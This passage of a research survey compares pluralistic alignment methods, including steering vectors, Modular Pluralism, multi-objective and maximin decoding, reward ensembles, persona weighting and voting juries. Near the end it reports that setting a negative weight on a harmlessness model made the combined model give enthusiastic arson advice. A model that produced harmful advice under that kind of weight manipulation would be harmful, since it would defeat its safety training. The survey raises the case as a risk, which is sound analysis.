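The most relevant measure is how often steering raised the probability of a user's preferred response more than that of the rejected one. The rate was 54.3% for the population vector, 55.3% for the ideal-point vectors and 59.9% for the dislike-weighted vectors, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 197 cases, each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the first two are not clearly better than chance. Diaconescu acknowledges that the differences between the three figures could be sampling error. The 59.9% is also the best result from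 several steering strengths, while the population figure comes from just one.

The thesis also compared the toxicity of the model's responses with that of the responses people preferred. At a strength of 0.6, the population vector reduced the average gap by 24%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.007). At 0.3, it reduced the gap by 31%, but this was not significant. Nearly all the improvement came from sensitive or borderline questions rather than ordinary ones.

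A population vector can make responses worse for an individual user even when it improves them on average. In one case, a user wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred a response that engaged with the claim. The unsteered model asked a question in return, and the steered model hedged, which was even further from what the user wanted.

The ideal-point vectors also show that directions can interfere when a developer combines them. Each vector combined four directions with weights that could be positive or negative, so the directions partly cancelled out. The resulting vectors had an average length of 0.059, compared with 1.59 for the population vector, and needed much greater strengths to have any effect. Rescaling them all to the same length made the text break down at a strength of 1. Diaconescu suggests that a short vector may mean there is little evidence about the user's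 preferences, in which case lengthening it amplifies noise.

The population vector also ruined the model's output when applied too strongly. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, rose from 7.7 without steering to 48,581 at a strength of 2, as the model repeated itself in loops. Changing each token's activation affects the tokens that follow, so small distortions can build up over a long answer.

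Milder steering can damage some abilities and spare others. Diaconescu found no measurable change on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at a strength of 0.6. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models of up to 14 billion parameters to reason without being swayed by an argument's content. At moderate strengths, the models stayed mostly fluent, but their factual knowledge got sharply worse. The useful range of strengths depends on how each study scales its vectors, so a developer has to measure the side effects of every new vector.

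Diaconescu did not compare the personal vectors with a prompt containing the same user's past ratings. Steering would have to beat such a prompt to justify the extra work.

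## Tests of giving each group its own predictor

With a mixed prompt or a pooled steering vector, group B's influence depends on the model and the number of examples. Decoding-time combination merges separate predictions for each group by a stated rule, so a developer can see and change B's weight. The predictions can come from one model with a different prompt for each group or from separately trained models. Most tests so far used separately trained models, and many of them combined objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than groups of people.

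### How the rule changes the answer

Suppose the predictor for group A gives "approve" a probability of 0.9, and the one for group B gives it 0.1.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Combined chance of "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.79 |

The second row is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1. The geometric mean raises each probability to the power of its group's weight and multiplies the results. That gives 0.9^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.580 for "approve" and 0.1^0.8 × 0.9^0.2 = 0.155 for "disapprove". Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.79 for "approve".

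An arithmetic mean weighted by population suits distributional pluralism. If A makes up 80% of the town, 74% of residents approve, and the model approves 74% of the time. Equal weights ignore group size, so the result matches the town only if the groups are the same size. The geometric mean doesn't reproduce any population's opinions, but it can help to choose one compromise answer for everyone. For steerable pluralism, the developer gives the chosen group all the weight. Overton pluralism needs a text that contains both views, and averaging "approve" and "disapprove" can't produce one.

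The geometric mean also responds more to strong objections. If B's probability of approval drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the weighted arithmetic mean falls only from 0.74 to 0.72, while the geometric mean falls from 0.79 to 0.59. If the probability is zero, B vetoes the answer, however small its positive weight. Pluralistic decoding, the formula that Luo and colleagues tested, instead gives confident predictions less weight.

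Combining predictions token by token causes another problem in longer answers. Suppose A's predictor always writes "Lend it" and then "because family comes first", while B's writes "Don't" and then "because your savings come first". If software draws each half from A with probability 0.8 and from B with probability 0.2, the halves come from different groups 32% of the time, which might produce "Lend it, because your savings come first", an answer neither group would write. Real predictors use the text so far, so they would often avoid such an obvious mismatch, but B's predictor would still have to continue an answer that B rejects. Choosing one group at random and using its predictor for the whole answer avoids the problem and keeps the 80/20 split.

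### Modular Pluralism

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known system of this kind. The system leaves a large main model unchanged, but it still requires training a set of smaller "community models" to work alongside it. The researchers made these by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets and from social media.

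Each community model first writes a comment on the user's question. What happens next depends on the aim:

- **Overton mode:** the main model summarises all the comments in one response.
- **Steerable mode:** the main model picks the comment that best reflects a requested attribute and answers with that comment in its prompt.
- **Distributional mode:** the main model predicts an answer separately after reading each comment, and software averages the predictions.

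The distributional mode computes the weighted average d = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the prediction after comment i and wᵢ is the commenting community's share of the population, such as the proportion of registered Republicans. Only this mode gives each community an explicit weight. In Overton mode, the main model determines how much of each comment to include. On average, only 51% of the comments were reflected at all in the final response, so a minority's view can still be left out. Comments from the social media models were reflected more often (58%) than those from the news models (45%).

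Feng and colleagues tested six main models, from Llama-2-7B to ChatGPT. The table gives results for the post-trained versions of two of them. For the fourth column, the researchers prompted the models for diverse values and perspectives.

| Test | Main model | No adjustment | Prompt for diversity | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a value supports an action, accuracy | Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
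| | ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Most common survey answer of an American group, accuracy | Llama-2-13B | 44.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon distance from national survey answers (lower is better) | Llama-2-13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.286 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The system did best in every row, but the largest gain is less impressive than it looks because Llama started at the level of guessing. Without adjustment, its accuracy averaged over the first test's three possible answers was 33%. On the American survey, ChatGPT gained only about three points.

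For Overton pluralism, the system raised coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average. Five human annotators and GPT-4 also preferred its answers to those from the diversity prompt. The win rate was 45.8% higher in one of these two evaluations and 16.5% higher in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure is from the human evaluation.

The results depended on the choice of communities. On the international survey, the distance fell most for the United States (25.8%) and least for Nigeria (9.3%), which fits the mostly American training text. For Llama-2-13B without post-training, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding one community model trained on texts about African culture then cut the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average, and adding an Asian one cut it by 5.2% for Japan and India. Results for the other countries stayed about the same.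 This is an advantage over a mixed prompt, where adding one group's examples reduces every other group's share.

The diversity prompt contained an instruction but no preference examples, so the results don't show whether a trained community model represents a group better than a prompt with that group's own ratings, which is the comparison that matters most here. Prompting with ratings would also take less compute. Feng and colleagues argue that a few 7-billion-parameter models add little compute to a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but in distributional mode the main model also has to run once for each community's comment, so six communities require six runs.

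No method has clearly replaced Modular Pluralism. PICACO, which searches for a better instruction, balanced several values more successfully but cannot assign weights to groups. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) compares its own role-based method with all three modes of Modular Pluralism. The main models in the original tests are now several generations old, and newer ones may gain less from a small model's comments.

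### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive a combination rule from the way developers train models. They start with one model per objective, each trained to earn a high reward without straying far from a shared reference model. Under the standard KL penalty, the ideal result of that training is

πᵢ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(Rᵢ(y | x) / β)

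Here π_ref is the reference model, Rᵢ(y | x) is the reward that objective i gives to response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If we raise each model's probability to the power of its weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to one, and multiply the results, we get

Πᵢ πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(y | x) / β)

This is the model that training on the weighted sum of the rewards would ideally have produced. A weighted geometric mean can therefore stand in for a new round of training every time someone changes the weights. In practice, the method applies the rule to one token at a time and takes the token with the highest combined score:

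next token = argmaxₛ Πᵢ πᵢ(y_<t, s | x)^wᵢ

where y_<t is the text so far and s is a candidate token.

The method is unsuitable for distributional pluralism because it always takes the top token. In the example above, a 0.79 chance of approval becomes approval every time, and B's answer never appears. The mathematical result applies to whole responses, whereas the method works token by token, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may lower quality.

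One test combined Llama-2-7B models trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, the combination earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters, the main alternative that needs no further training. However, retraining on the weighted rewards balanced harmlessness and humour better than the combination did.

A second experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter model for coding with two 13-billion-parameter models, one for safety and one for general quality. With equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a reasoning test, where the best single model scored 49.4. But it scored only 22.0 on a coding test, lower than any of the three models alone, which scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4. Giving the coding model a weight of 0.75 raised the coding score to 45.1, so the weights needed tuning.

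The method requires a trained model for every objective, and all the models must run for every token. They must share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. They need less memory if they differ only in small add-on sets of parameters. To apply the method to groups, a developer would need enough preference data from each group to train a model, which may rule out the smallest groups.

### Protecting the worst-off

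A weighted sum of the groups' scores can still favor an answer that one group rates poorly. Suppose one model per group, trained on that group's ratings, scores three answers to the question about lending a sister a month's pay.

| Answer | Score from A | Score from B | Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lend it" | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| "Lend half and agree a date for repayment" | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
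| "Don't" | 1 | 9 | 2.6 | 1 |

"Lend it" has the highest weighted average, and it would also come first with equal weights (6, 5.5 and 5). A maximin rule picks the compromise, because its lower score is higher than the lower score of either other answer.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply this idea while the model writes. Their method uses value functions, which are trained networks that predict from an unfinished text how well the finished one will score on an objective. It repeats four steps:

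1. The model writes 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each.
2. The value functions score every continuation on every objective.
3. An algorithm finds the weights that make the predicted result look worst, which shifts weight towards the objective that is doing badly.
4. The program keeps the continuation with the highest score under those weights.

Using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers scored each answer on helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared the lower of its two scores with the lower score of the unmodified model's answer. According to GPT-4o, the method won 59.1% of these comparisons, against 57.6% for the same procedure with fixed equal weights. With about a thousand test prompts, a gap that small could easily be chance. The advantage was larger when measured by the trained reward models, up to 20% over the baselines. In a test with up to ten values, such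 as autonomy and compassion, the method still did better than equal weights, but both did worse as the number of values grew.

Most of the extra computation comes from writing and scoring 16 candidate answers. The method took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for equal weights and 0.32 for an ordinary answer. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the method's answers. It won 57.9% of comparisons at ordinary speed, but its objectives can't be changed later.

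Nobody in this experiment belonged to a group, and applying maximin to groups raises a new difficulty because their scores must be comparable. If group B's members rate everything at the bottom of the scale, B always has the lowest score and alone determines the answer. Maximin would also protect a tiny group as much as a large one, which some people would consider fair and others wouldn't.

Other recent methods keep the same basic design. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) uses value models to combine objectives and leaves the main model unchanged. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) compares candidates in pairs, because a small error in one reward can otherwise change which candidate scores highest. It reports better results than five earlier decoding-time methods on a set of objectives that includes harmlessness.

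### Ensembles that match a population

The methods so far require someone to define the groups or objectives first. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead learn a set of viewpoints from disagreements among annotators, without knowing who the annotators are. Each viewpoint is a reward function, a model that scores answers. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

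For example, if 70% of annotators prefer answer 1, a single reward function that ranks answer 1 higher has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two functions have no error if the one with a weight of 0.7 ranks answer 1 higher and the one with a weight of 0.3 ranks answer 2 higher.

The paper proves that the number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. A small ensemble therefore exists, but finding a perfect one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. The researchers instead build the ensemble step by step, training each new reward model on the errors left by the previous ones and then adjusting all the weights.

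On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models built on Llama-3-8B had a lower error than any single function that always takes one side. The gains levelled off at around six models. That benchmark is fairly easy to beat, because even a single reward model can represent a 70/30 split if its score difference is treated as a probability. An ensemble's advantage is that each reward function can guide a language model with a consistent outlook. This requires fine-tuning a language model for each function, but the experiments used the best of 100 sampled answers instead.

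Predicting how annotators split between each pair of answers does not identify the groups. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether to lend money to family and on whether to take in a parent. Half could favour family duty on both questions and half on neither, or half could favour only lending and half only taking in the parent. Both groupings produce the same percentages, so the data can't show which viewpoints are real.

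The paper also describes how to remove "outlier" reward functions, which disagree with the population much more than the best available function does. This protects against extreme views but could also remove the views of a genuine minority. Suppose 90% of a town takes one side on every question and 10% takes the other. The majority's function then disagrees with a random resident 10% of the time, and the minority's function does so 90% of the time. If functions count as outliers when their disagreement rate is more than three times the lowest rate, the method would remove the minority's function.

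Halpern and colleagues prefer training to persona prompts because models told to imitate a viewpoint often produce stereotypes. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) shows that imperfect personas can still be useful in combination, without training a language model. A language model writes up to 300 varied personas and answers a survey as each of them. A regression then finds weights that make the combined answers match real survey results, while a penalty sets many of the weights to zero.

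On 14 American surveys, the researchers fitted the weights on 85% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The mean squared error was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points per answer. It was 0.025 for personas from a simpler prompt and 0.029 for personas based on census data, even though both used the same regression. On one survey, replacing the fitted weights with a simple average of the personas raised the error from 0.0087 to 0.0332. Each survey cost about $0.80.

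Personas need not resemble the people whose answers they reproduce. Once the researchers had refitted the weights, personas written for the United States gave a lower error on a Hong Kong survey than personas written for Hong Kong. However, the Hong Kong personas did better more often on questions where the two populations really differed, which are the questions that matter most for a minority. Weights fitted to one survey are not guaranteed to work on another topic. Because the method matches totals, a persona's weight is not the share of any real group.

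### Fixed constraints and adjustable weights

A fixed constraint sometimes protects a value better than a change in its weight. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a paper at ICML 2026, divides values into objectives that a system may trade off and constraints that should remain non-negotiable. The paper argues that people's values differ, so a system must handle several conflicting objectives, and that research on safe reinforcement learning already offers ways to keep some requirements fixed while a system pursues others. Since nobody can retrain a large model for every combination of preferences, it concludes that the trade-offs have to be controlled when the model is used.

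*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes how a system could first remove every option that breaks a constraint, such as privacy or consent, and then weigh the rest. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness but only 2 for privacy because it reveals a relative's illness, and another scores 5 for helpfulness and 9 for privacy. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for privacy, the first answer wins by 7.6 to 5.8. If the system requires a privacy score of at least 7, it removes the first answer before weighing.

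Adjustable weights alone may be unsafe, because the rule used by Shi and colleagues also accepts negative weights. In their experiments, when they lowered the weight of a model trained for harmlessness from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice about arson. A user with full control over the weights could make the same change.

The distinction between constraints and objectives works less well when groups disagree about which values are constraints. Group A might consider caring for a parent non-negotiable, while group B treats it as one consideration among several. Making it a constraint gives A's view priority over everything B cares about, while making it an objective adopts B's view. If the groups' constraints conflict, the filter may reject every answer.

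### Who sets the weights

Even where trade-offs are acceptable, someone has to choose them. The methods above take their weights from very different places.

| Method | Training needed | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Modular Pluralism*, distributional mode | One small model per community | Population shares |
| Shi and colleagues | One language model per objective | The user or developer |
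| Son and colleagues | One value function per objective | Calculated to protect the weakest objective |
| Halpern and colleagues | Several reward models, then a language model for each | Fitted to annotators' votes |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Fitted to survey answers |

One reply to the objection is that ordinary training also sets group weights, but leaves them unstated. *One Model for All* (2026) notes that standard training commits a model to a single average preference chosen by the developer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) argues that an explicit rule is better because people can audit, debate and change it. This is a good reason to publish the weights, but it doesn't help anyone choose them.

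Another reply is to get the weights from data. But even population shares depend on someone's choice of which population counts and how to divide it into groups. An American news audience, for example, has no obvious share of the population of Japan. Son and colleagues warn that weights tuned on one set of questions may not suit the next, and that demographic information doesn't reliably predict what an individual wants. Their own solution avoids specifying weights by adopting the maximin rule, which is itself a view about fairness.

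Freedman proposes choosing answers by a vote among personal reward models. The system learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each person as a mix of them. Earlier work suggests that learning a person's mix may take as few as ten comparisons. For each question, a jury of these personal models ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule selects the winner. Because the jury ranks finished answers, the method avoids the incoherence caused by merging tokens and could work with a closed model.

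The choice of voting rule can decide the result. Suppose a jury of 20 ranks the three answers about the loan as follows.

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Lend it | Lend half | Don't |
| 7 | Don't | Lend half | Lend it |
| 4 | Lend half | Don't | Lend it |

"Lend it" wins if only first choices count. Under instant-runoff voting, "lend half" drops out first, its four votes go to "don't", and "don't" wins by 11 to 9. "Lend half" wins under Copeland's method, which compares the answers in pairs, because it beats each of the others. Language models tend to produce several nearly identical answers, so Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which keeps such answers from splitting the vote. But no voting rule has every desirable property, and her experiments confirm that both the rule and the make-up of the jury can substantially change the outcome.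 Those experiments used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so whether real groups would accept a jury's verdict remains untested.
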